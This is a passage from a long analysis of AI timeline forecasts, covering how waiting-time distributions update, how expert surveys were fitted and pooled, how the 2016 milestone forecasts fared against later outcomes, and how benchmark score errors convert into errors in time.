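You can calculate the median remaining wait for a Weibull distribution by hand. With a median of 5 years and k = 2, the exponent after 2 years is (2/5)², or 0.16. Halving the remaining chance adds 1 to the exponent, making it 1.16. Multiplying the square root of 1.16 by 5 gives 5.4 years from the date of the forecast. Subtracting the 2 years that have passed leaves a median remaining wait of 3.4 years. The table gives the median remaining wait for several distributions that all start with a median of 5 years.

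| Distribution | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Exponential | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Log-logistic, b = 1.58 | 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 19 |

After ten years without the milestone, the forecasters in these rows would disagree about how much longer it will take. One using a Weibull distribution with k = 2 would think it is probably about a year away. One using an exponential would think it is as far away as it was at the start, and one using a lognormal would think it is further away than ever.

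After two years, all of the waits are longer than the three years a forecaster would get by keeping the original date, because ruling out the early part of a distribution always pushes the median later. Someone who gives a median of 2031 in 2026 and still gives 2031 in 2028 has either seen evidence in the meantime that AI will arrive sooner or hasn't updated.

The multiples change too. The lognormal forecaster started with an 80% range of 1.4 to 18 years. Two years later, their range for the remaining wait is 0.6 to 18 years around a median of 4.3, so the multiples have changed from 0.28 and 3.6 to 0.15 and 4.2. Multiplying the new median by the old multiples would give 1.2 to 15 years, which is too narrow at both ends. Only the exponential keeps the same multiples. A forecaster who applies the same two multiples to a new median every year is therefore either assuming a constant hazard or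 treating each year's forecast as a new one with its own shape.

If a forecast includes some probability that AI never arrives, that probability rises with each year that passes without an arrival. With a 10% initial probability of never and the ten-year lognormal for the remaining 90%, the probability of never rises to 18% after ten years without an arrival, 31% after twenty and 45% after thirty.

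The table is best read as the update for a forecaster who learns only that the AI being forecast has not yet arrived. In practice, forecasters also see benchmark scores, new models and research budgets, and these can easily outweigh the effect of waiting.

### The shapes that AI researchers state

People who forecast AI rarely name a distribution, but some surveys ask them for several points, which imply a shape. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked when AI could do 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee, and when machines could take over four occupations. It also asked about two much broader milestones: when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could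 do the same for every occupation.

Each participant gave three points for each milestone. Half estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 in the question about all tasks). Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the fitted curves. In the averaged curve, machines that can do all tasks had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

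Expectations have changed since then. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the group's 2024 survey under the headline "sooner than we thought", and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. But the answers still show how wide a range researchers put around a median.

The most direct evidence is the raw answers from people who were given fixed probabilities, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates before any curve fitting. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey asked for dates at the same three probabilities for "high-level machine intelligence", and let people answer "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted 2025) gives the median dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are 9, 27 and 62 years after 2013.

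| Question | Median answer for 10% | Median answer for 50% | Median answer for 90% | Multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 2023 | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 0.25 and 2.5 |
| All occupations, 2023 | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 0.57 and 1.4 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2012–13 | 9 years | 27 years | 62 years | 0.33 and 2.3 |

The multiples for all tasks are close to the clinical pair and to a gamma with shape 1.5. The 2012–13 multiples match a gamma with shape 2 almost exactly. Both sets are narrower than an exponential, so the typical answers imply a hazard that rises over time, as if researchers thought the milestone needed one or two things to happen in order.

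That reading is tentative because each column is the median of many people's answers. There may be no one who gave the whole row, and the median of individual ratios could differ from this ratio of medians. The answers for 2023 are also suspiciously round, and a person who thinks "five, twenty, fifty" may not have any particular hazard in mind.

The row for occupations shows a problem with applying any fixed pair of multiples to the median. Its median wait is 3.5 times as long as the one for tasks, so fixed multiples would make its 80% range 3.5 times as wide. The range for tasks spans 45 years, so the range for occupations would span almost 160, but it spans only 60. In these answers, at least, uncertainty grew much more slowly than the median wait.

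### Fitting curves to three points

Adamczewski's main objection to the gamma fits follows from the fact that a gamma distribution has only two parameters. Once the curve passes through someone's 10% and 50% points, its 90% point is fixed. The fit is good if the person's own 90% answer happens to match that point. Otherwise, the fitted curve misrepresents at least one of their three answers.

How the gamma misrepresents a person's answers depends on how a good fit is defined. Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimized the sum of squared differences between the probabilities the person gave and those on the curve. Adamczewski found that when the gamma couldn't match all three points, this method tended to match two and miss the third. In the worst examples, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the median.

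One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The fit therefore reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Yet the squared error is only about 0.01, the same as for a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%.

Adamczewski recommends log loss instead of squared error. For each point, log loss is −[p ln q + (1−p) ln(1−q)], where p is the person's probability and q is the curve's. It heavily penalizes a curve that gives a probability near 0% or 100% when the person was less sure. Turning 90% into 99.98% raises the loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the squared-error fits were extreme misfits, which log loss avoided.

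The method loses accuracy at the early and late edges, which is a serious fault for anyone who wants multiples. A researcher could read the 10% and 90% points off thousands of fitted gamma distributions and get ranges that many of the respondents would have rejected.

The pooled curve hardly changed, though, when Adamczewski refitted the survey with log loss, then with Weibull and generalized gamma distributions, and then with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but writes that he doesn't fully understand it.

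The choice of distribution can move the 90% point of an individual forecast from 24 years to 40 when only two numbers are available. But it made very little difference to the pooled curve when well over a thousand people had each given three numbers, because the differences between people determine most of that curve's shape.

### Pooling

Grace and colleagues combined many people's curves into one by taking the average probability at each date. Adamczewski instead took the median probability at each date, which gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability.

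The method used to combine forecasts can greatly affect the range. Three imaginary forecasters have medians of 5, 20 and 80 years, each with a narrow lognormal distribution (σ = 0.5) whose 80% range runs from 0.53 to 1.9 times its median. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 20 years and a range from about 4 to 104 years, or 0.19 to 5.2 times the median. Taking the median probability returns the middle forecaster's curve, with a range from 11 to 38 years. The average gives a wider range because it counts all of the disagreement between forecasters as uncertainty, which the median ignores here.

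The survey answers behave similarly. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the average probability was always higher than the median at early dates and lower at late dates. The difference was largest in the forecasts for "all occupations". At 2040 and 2060, most researchers' fitted curves were at very low probabilities, but a few high curves pulled up the average. By 2100, one large group of curves was near zero and another was near 100%.

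The table converts the pooled 20%, 50% and 80% dates to waiting times from 2023, and then to multiples. The 20% and 80% dates bound a 60% range, which is narrower than the 80% ranges above.

| Curve | 20% date | Median date | 80% date | Multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 0.33 and 3.6 |
| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 0.32 and 9.4 |
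| Both questions together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.50 and 1.6 |
| Exponential, for comparison | | | | 0.32 and 2.3 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the median for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues reported.)

The early side of both averaged curves is almost exactly exponential. Their 20% points are at 0.33 and 0.32 of the median, compared with 0.32 for an exponential. The 10% points also fit. For all tasks, the 10% date was 2027, which is 4 years into a 24-year median, or 0.17 of it, compared with 0.15 for an exponential.

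On the late side, the pooled curve rises much more slowly than an exponential. An exponential with a 24-year median would reach 80% in about 2079, three decades before the pooled curve does. For occupations, an exponential would reach 80% around 2225, but the pooled curve gets there in 2843. A likely reason is that a minority think the wait will be extremely long or endless. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference. Averaging probabilities weights everyone's forecast equally, so the "never" answers have the same effect as the chance of never in the earlier table. They move the late edge centuries later and leave the early edge unchanged.

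Adamczewski's own curve has a 60% range of only 0.5 to 1.6 times the median. Pooling by median isn't the only reason the range is narrower, since he also combined the two questions and used flexible distributions, but he notes that taking medians always concentrated the probability. He describes his confidence that the median is the better choice as "very low".

He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person gives a 1% chance and another gives 10%, their average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person gave 0.1% instead, the average would fall only to 5.05%, but the geometric result would fall to 1.0%. The method wouldn't work on the survey because many of the fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result. For the two broad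 milestones, he estimated that the plain average gave roughly the same curve as the geometric method would if every probability below 10% were raised to 10% and every one above 90% were lowered to 90%. This is awkward for anybody building an 80% range, because its edges are the 10% and 90% points.

Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around their average curve. It shows how precisely a sample of this size measures the average opinion, so it isn't a range from worst to best case. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, and they warn that this doesn't mean the researchers had come to agree. Adamczewski prefers to shade the middle half of the individual curves. For all tasks or occupations by 2048, that half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance.

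### Wording

The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as pooling does. For all tasks, people given fixed dates had a pooled median of 34 years, and people given fixed probabilities had one of 17. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigned people to a version at random, so the gap comes from the question rather than from differences between the groups.

The same thing happened with narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of retail sales jobs, people who were given fixed dates put the chance for 2043 at a median of 50%. Among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked to name the years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

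The questions about tasks and occupations are also nearly the same question, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet their medians are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, and that the one about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found that seven reported either date, and six of those gave only the one for tasks.

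If wording changed only the median, each edge of the range would stay the same multiple of the median. In the forecasts for "all tasks", the early edge did. People who were given fixed dates had median answers of a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40, so their 10% point was a quarter of their median. The ratio was the same for the people who answered 5 and 20 years. The late edge for the fixed-date group is unknown because the last date in the question was 40 years away.

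A survey on a different subject shows the opposite pattern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports forecasts by AI researchers and members of the public of when AI systems with subjective experience will exist, using the same two versions of the question. The average fitted probability for 2050 was 50% with fixed dates and 53% with fixed probabilities, but for 2025 it was 20% and 4%. The two medians are therefore within a few years of each other, while the 10% point falls before 2025 with fixed dates and after 2025 with fixed probabilities. An early multiple calculated from this survey would depend on which version of the question was used.

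Sarma and colleagues list two of the main weaknesses of expert surveys as framing effects and the possibility that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part. A forecaster can at least guard against the framing effect by answering both versions of the question and looking for the source of any disagreement before settling on a range.

The updating rules explain little of how the pooled medians actually changed. Researchers' median date for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. Under those rules, six years without an arrival would have moved it six years later with an exponential, or about five months later with a Weibull of k = 2. Instead it moved a year earlier, and then another 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The respondents weren't the same people each time, but presumably most of the 13-year shift was a response to the progress they had seen.

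All of these multiples, from the raw answers to the pooled curves, measure the shape of researchers' beliefs, not of outcomes. Researchers could agree on a range of 0.33 to 3.6 times the median while one milestone after another arrived at a tenth of the median, and more careful curve fitting or averaging would not reveal the error. Finding it requires forecasts old enough to compare with what happened, and the oldest in this series date from 2016.

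## How the 2016 milestone forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check forecasts from the 2016 survey. In May and June of that year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and they reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Besides the broad milestones, the survey listed 32 narrow ones, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

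Each researcher saw four of the 32 milestones, picked at random. As in the 2023 survey, some people gave probabilities for fixed dates, in this case 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The others gave a range, made up of the dates by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each milestone, but only about half of them gave a range, so each point on a range is the median of about 12 to 26 answers.

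The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to, even if none chose to. This makes it hard to tell when a task became feasible, because that can happen years before anyone tries it.

For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. These ranges start at half the median and end at one and a half times or double the median. The researchers gave an 80% chance to a range about as wide as the one that should hold 50% of patients under the clinical rule. Across all 32 milestones, the median starting point was 0.5 times the milestone's median forecast, and the median endpoint was 1.9 times. Only the range for proving theorems started as low as a quarter of its median, and none ended as high as three times its median. If the clinical multiples are about right for AI, nearly all of these ranges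 were too narrow.

### The first scoring

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that AI systems had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers' survey answers implied about nine milestones. To allow for the year a lab might need to reach a milestone, Levermore compared what AI could do six and a half years after the survey with the researchers' probabilities for five and a half years.

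He graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it didn't. Giving 70% to something that happens scores 0.09. Lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21, and giving 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

Levermore then multiplied every forecast wait by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ). Dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate and would have done worse if they had been generally more or less optimistic.

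One flaw is that he rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, the three levels the survey had asked about. The milestone for simple Python code had a 10% point of 3 years and a median of 10, so at five and a half years he counted it as 10%, although a straight line between the two points gives 24%. Angry Birds had a median of 4 years and a 90% point of 6, so he counted it as 50%, although a straight line gives 80%.

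Using straight lines throughout barely changes the researchers' score, now 0.22, because higher probabilities improve the score on milestones that arrived and worsen it on those that didn't. The scores for the shifted forecasts change more, to 0.23 for waits 1.5 times longer and 0.25 for waits 1.5 times shorter. The original medians still do best, but about four different judgments could erase their lead over the longer waits.

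The score is also less impressive because a very simple forecast would have matched it. Someone who expected nine arrivals, but had no idea which, would give every milestone a 28% chance and score 0.22. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, they scored 0.31. So the researchers knew something about which milestones would come first, but only enough to offset the risk of giving some much higher chances than others.

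### Eight milestones that test the edges

By February 2023, the 10% point had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, but the 90% point had passed for only three. Later outcomes give more evidence about the 90% points, and about the four milestones whose 10% points were ten years or more away. The waits below start from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey.

The biggest surprise was the Putnam competition, a six-hour exam for undergraduates in North America with 12 problems and 120 points. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants within 15 years, and a 50% chance within 35. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported a score of 118 on the previous year's exam, on which the best human had scored 90. Axiom tested its system on the next exam, on 6 December, with a proctor supplying the problems as each half began. The system solved eight of the 12 within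 the exam time and the other four afterwards, all with computer-checked proofs, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The best human on that exam scored 110 and the median entrant scored 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

Axiom's system solved eight problems within the time limit, worth at most 80 points, so under a strict reading it arguably lost to the best human. But the forecast's 10% point is not until 2031, and the exam has since become easy for AI. *LEAP* (2026) lists three systems that solved all 12 problems, and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports solving all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from past exams. The milestone took about 9.5 years to reach, or 0.27 of the median forecast.

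The milestone for theorems is harder to judge. It requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with those theorems itself. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In October, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*, OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions, which surely counts as routine.

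The remaining doubt is about choosing what to prove. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, list conjecturing among the skills their mathematics tests don't yet measure. They also gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find a topic for a blog post about mathematical AI and write it up. Only one post was both relevant and insightful. This is weak evidence about theorems, but it concerns choosing what to work on, a part of the milestone that solving a given problem doesn't test. If the October papers count, the milestone was reached after 10.4 years, just past the forecast's 10% point.

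The Angry Birds milestone is at the other extreme. The researchers thought it 90% likely to be met within six years. Levermore judged it unmet in February 2023, and Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reached the same conclusion that year. The six years had already passed, so the range missed even if a system has beaten the best players since. One defence is that the survey asked what a lab could do in a year, and no leading lab had much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds.

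Robots reached the 5 km milestone almost exactly on the median forecast date. The milestone requires a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). In April 2026, a robot that steered itself won the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record (Xinhua, 2026, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*). It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any human has run that distance.

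The laundry milestone requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. Levermore and Alexander both judged it unmet in 2023. The date by which the forecast gave it a 90% chance passed in mid-2026, so the forecast's success depends on whether a robot met the test between those dates.

Whether AI has reached the StarCraft milestone depends on how strictly you read the survey's wording, which specified beating the best human players using a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, but it couldn't reliably beat the very best, and it took its information from the game's software.

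As of February 2023, Levermore had found no good evidence that AI could write a school history essay that would get high marks, but Alexander dates that milestone to 2023, the median forecast year. Both judged that AI had not yet composed a song good enough for the US Top 40.

| Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% points (years) | Status | Wait (years) | Ratio to median | Position in the range | Source of the judgment |
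|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | Met, late 2025 | 9.5 | 0.27 | Before the 10% point | *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Axiom |
| Find and prove top theorems | 10, 50, 90 | Disputed, October 2026 | 10.4 or more | 0.21 or more | After the 10% point | The Information, Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | Unmet in 2023 | Over 6.7 | Over 1.7 | After the 90% point | Levermore, Alexander |
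| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | Unmet in 2023 | Over 6.7 | Over 1.2 | Undecided | Levermore, Alexander |
| Win a 5 km race | 5, 10, 20 | Met, April 2026 | 9.9 | 0.99 | Inside | Xinhua |
| Beat the best at StarCraft | 2, 5, 10 | Disputed, unmet in 2023 on the strict wording | 3.4, or over 6.7 | 0.7, or over 1.3 | Inside or undecided | Levermore |
| Write a school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | Met, 2023 | About 7 | 1.0 | Inside | Alexander |
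| Compose a Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | Unmet in 2023 | Over 6.7 | Over 0.67 | Undecided | Levermore, Alexander |

### The other 24

Alexander gives only the arrival year for ten more milestones, so each wait could be wrong by about six months in either direction.

| Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% points (years) | Year met | Ratio to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 2019 | 1.0 |
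| Sort images into unfamiliar classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 2021 | 1.1 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Transcribe speech | 5, 10, 20 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 3, 5, 10 | 2022 | 1.2 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 3, 5, 10 | 2022 | 1.2 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 2022 | 0.6 |
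| Answer questions with no settled answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 5, 10, 15 | 2022 | 0.6 |

Levermore counted the same ten milestones as met and judged the other 14 unmet in February 2023. The ratios for those 14 are censored, so the table shows each one's lowest possible value.

| Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% points (years) | Ratio to median |
|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2, 5, 10 | Over 1.3 |
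| Handle phone banking | 3, 6, 10 | Over 1.1 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 3, 7, 15 | Over 0.96 |
| Recognize an object after one labelled picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | Over 0.84 |
| Beat the best at Go with a human amount of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | Over 0.79 |
| Five milestones: learn a language from subtitled films, read aloud like an actor, pick up a random game in ten minutes, beat professionals at all Atari games, build any Lego set | 5, 10, 15 | Over 0.67 |
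| Two milestones: imitate a Taylor Swift song, work out the physics of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | Over 0.67 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10, 20, 50 | Over 0.34 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 10, 30, 50 | Over 0.22 |

Levermore published these judgments two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so they describe AI at that time, not today. AI has very likely reached several of the 14 milestones since then, including translation and reading aloud.

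A fair estimate of the typical ratio still needs the same cutoff date for all 32 milestones. News reports cover successes, such as robots breaking records or systems acing the Putnam, but rarely cover what AI still can't do. Adding only the successes since 2023 would therefore make the waits look too short. With a mid-2023 cutoff, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 36% of milestones arrived within their median forecast wait and half arrived within about 1.2 times that wait. Only 11 milestones had arrived by then, so the margin of error on the 36% is about 20 percentage points in either direction, and the medians could have been unbiased or somewhat too early.

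The first of the fixed dates passed in mid-2026, so the probabilities given for it can now be checked too. The median probabilities for each milestone add up to about 13 arrivals within ten years, while the answers from people who named the years themselves imply about 19. At least 13 milestones had arrived by mid-2026, and the true number is probably higher, so the outcome may lie between the two groups' expectations.

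### Counting hits and misses

Of the 14 milestones that can already be placed inside or outside their 80% ranges, 12 arrived inside, one arrived before its 10% point, and one had not arrived by its 90% point. The resulting 86% coverage is provisional because 18 milestones are undecided and the count depends on what "feasible" means.

On a strict reading, a milestone counts as reached only if a public system has done exactly what the question describes, which rules out three of the milestones counted as reached. Nobody has held a 5 km race between a robot and the fastest human runners. The Python question allows the system only a specification and some examples, and the question about sorting numbers rules out giving it the form of the solution. Language models don't meet either condition, because they have seen many sorting programs in training.

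On a loose reading, a task becomes feasible up to a year before a lab finishes it, so every arrival date moves earlier by up to a year. This reading also means counting AlphaStar and the 722 papers, and assuming that a leading lab could have mastered Angry Birds in time if it had wanted to. Theorems and the new-angle video then arrive before their 10% points, as the Putnam already did. Speech transcription, open-ended questions and explaining game moves arrive right at theirs.

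| Reading | Before the 10% point | Inside the range | After the 90% point | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| As judged above | 1 | 12 | 1 | 18 |
| Loose | 3 to 6 | 10 to 13 | 0 | 16 |

The early edges are easier to assess than the late ones because every milestone except the newly discovered language and the bestselling novel has either arrived or passed its 10% point. If the ranges were calibrated, about three of those 30 milestones should have arrived before their 10% points. One did in the middle row, a shortfall that could easily be chance, and three to six did under the loose reading. There's no sign here that the early edges were badly wrong, although most were at half the median.

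Only nine milestones have reached their 90% points. Four were met in time and Angry Birds wasn't. The other four (laundry, StarCraft, phone banking and the quick Atari player) had 90% points in mid-2026, and the tables above have no judgments on them since 2023. So between one and five of the nine missed their 90% points, whereas calibrated ranges would have about one such miss. We would learn more about the late end of the ranges from new judgments on these four than from everything else in the survey.

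### Early for language, late for games

Lengthening or shortening all the forecast waits worsened Levermore's scores. This could be because the medians were about right, but errors in opposite directions would produce the same result. For example, if half the milestones take half as long as forecast and the other half take twice as long, moving all the forecasts in one direction improves half of them and makes the other half worse.

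The six milestones that arrived in 0.5 or 0.6 of the median forecast time all involve language, speech, code or video. Five others were still unmet in February 2023, after their median dates had passed. Three of these are games (Angry Birds, StarCraft and the quick Atari player), and the other two are laundry and phone banking. Levermore also thought that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower than expected in games and robotics.

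Most of the late milestones are software, so the common idea that software came early and physical tasks came late is only half right. Only three of the 32 milestones need a robot body, and one of them, the 5 km race, arrived on time. The other two, laundry and Lego, require skilled hands. In August 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, but *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) notes that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part.

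Effort probably explains some of the pattern. Language models attracted far more investment after 2016 than programs that play Angry Birds. Xinhua reported that 666 teams entered the robot games where the 100-metre record was broken, more than double the previous year's number. A forecaster in 2016 would have had to predict what people would work on as well as how hard each task was.

Ranges built on these medians could have good coverage overall and still start too late for language milestones and end too early for game milestones. Hamill's example of the three students shows the same problem.

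### The same questions six years later

The 2016 forecasts also look better than the next set. In summer 2022, the survey team put the same 32 questions to a new panel, about 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. When Alexander compared the two sets, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 panel's medians and none had arrived later. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the panel had given them a 10% chance.

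Some of these milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. AI reached the poker milestone in 2019, but the panel's median for it was 2027. Respondents may have misread the question, since it's odd for a survey to ask when something will happen if it already has. A better test is the five milestones that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel's medians for those were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. The actual times were about 0.03 to 0.06 times the medians, so even a range starting at a quarter of the median would have missed all five.

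Alexander suspects that people were giving a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. He connects this to Platt's law, a half-joking rule that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. On this view, the 2016 panel's "about five to ten years" happened to suit the tasks, and the 2022 panel gave a similar answer when many of the tasks were months away. If forecasters had reasoned only this way, all the forecast dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016, but the median change was three years.

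The new panel corrected some large errors. It moved the median for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, about a year after AI actually reached the milestone. But it also moved the median for the 5 km race from 2026, which turned out to be right, to 2032.

Multiples fitted only to the 2016 survey would have failed on the same questions six years later, even though the researchers came from the same conferences. AI progress had sped up, and the typical waits in the forecasts hadn't shortened to match.

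### Older predictions of human-level AI

The habit that Alexander describes is evidently an old one. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

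These 95 predictions can't calibrate a range. Most are single dates without probabilities, and it's often unclear whether the date is a median or the year by which the predictor felt sure the event would happen. They also all concern the same event, so they can be checked against only one outcome, and by most definitions the event hasn't happened yet.

Even once human-level AI arrives, the ratios will mostly reflect when people made their predictions. Suppose it arrives in 2030. Someone who said "20 years" in 1970 gets a ratio of 3, and someone who said "20 years" in 2010 gets a ratio of 1, although the second person may have known no more than the first.

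## What benchmark forecasts show about errors in time

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when AI would reach each milestone, so you can compare their answers directly with arrival dates. Most AI forecasts since then have been about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Forecasters usually predict the best score on a given date, so their errors are in percentage points, but finding multiples for a waiting time requires errors in years.

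### Turning a score error into a time error

Half of the conversion from scores to times needs no assumptions, because the record score on an unchanging test never falls. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the record will be at least 62% a year from now, they also give a 50% chance that some system will reach 62% within the year. A median forecast of 62% in one year therefore implies a median wait of one year to reach 62%.

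The ends of a score range also convert to forecasts of timing. The top of an 80% range is a score that the forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of reaching by the forecast date, so that date is the 10% point in the forecast of when AI will reach that score. The same date is the 90% point for the score at the bottom of the range. If the result lands above the range, AI reached the higher score before its 10% point, and if it lands below, AI had not reached the lower score by its 90% point.

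The conversion also requires finding when AI actually reached the forecast score. Without a dated record of scores, you have to estimate this by dividing the error in points by the points gained per month.

Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, is a good example. The best score was 35% at the start of a survey about AI progress in 2025. The survey's median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the actual result was 82%.

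1. The forecast required a gain of 27 points.
2. The actual gain was 47 points in about 12 months, or 3.9 points a month.
3. At that pace, AI reached 62% after about 7 months.
4. The forecast wait was 12 months, so the observed-to-forecast ratio is 27/47, or 0.57.

The forecast was 20 points too low, which comes to about five months too late.

A straight line is only a rough approximation, since scores on many benchmarks follow an S-curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Replacing each score p with its log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), before taking the ratio allows for this. For Cybench, that changes the ratio only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52.

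The curve matters much more near the top. If the log odds rise by 2 a year, about as fast as they did on Cybench in 2025, going from 49% to 51% takes two weeks, while going from 96% to 98% takes more than four months. On this curve AI never reaches 100%, so a forecast of a perfect score has no finite time error.

The same survey includes an example of this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was 71.7% at the start, the median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The delay in reaching the forecast score depends on where the scores level off.

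| Assumed path of the score | Estimated ratio for reaching 88% |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.8 |
| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 2.1 |
| S-curve levelling off at 95% | 2.3 |
| S-curve levelling off at 90% | 3.0 |
| Any curve levelling off at 87% | Never arrives |

None of these ceilings is far-fetched. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are flawed, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. It also found that the models it tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, although later models could solve more. After a miss of seven points, the milestone could therefore take nearly twice as long as forecast, take three times as long, or never be reached. We know only that the ratio is more than 1, so it's better to treat the milestone as censored.

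Saturation can also hide how early AI reached a forecast score. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher recalls forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. By then an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder test. A MATH score close to 100% in July 2025 would show only that AI had passed 30% sometime in the previous four years. You would need the scores from the years in between to find out when.

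### One year ahead

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey, and 421 people took part. Most heard about it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so respondents were much more bullish than the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues.

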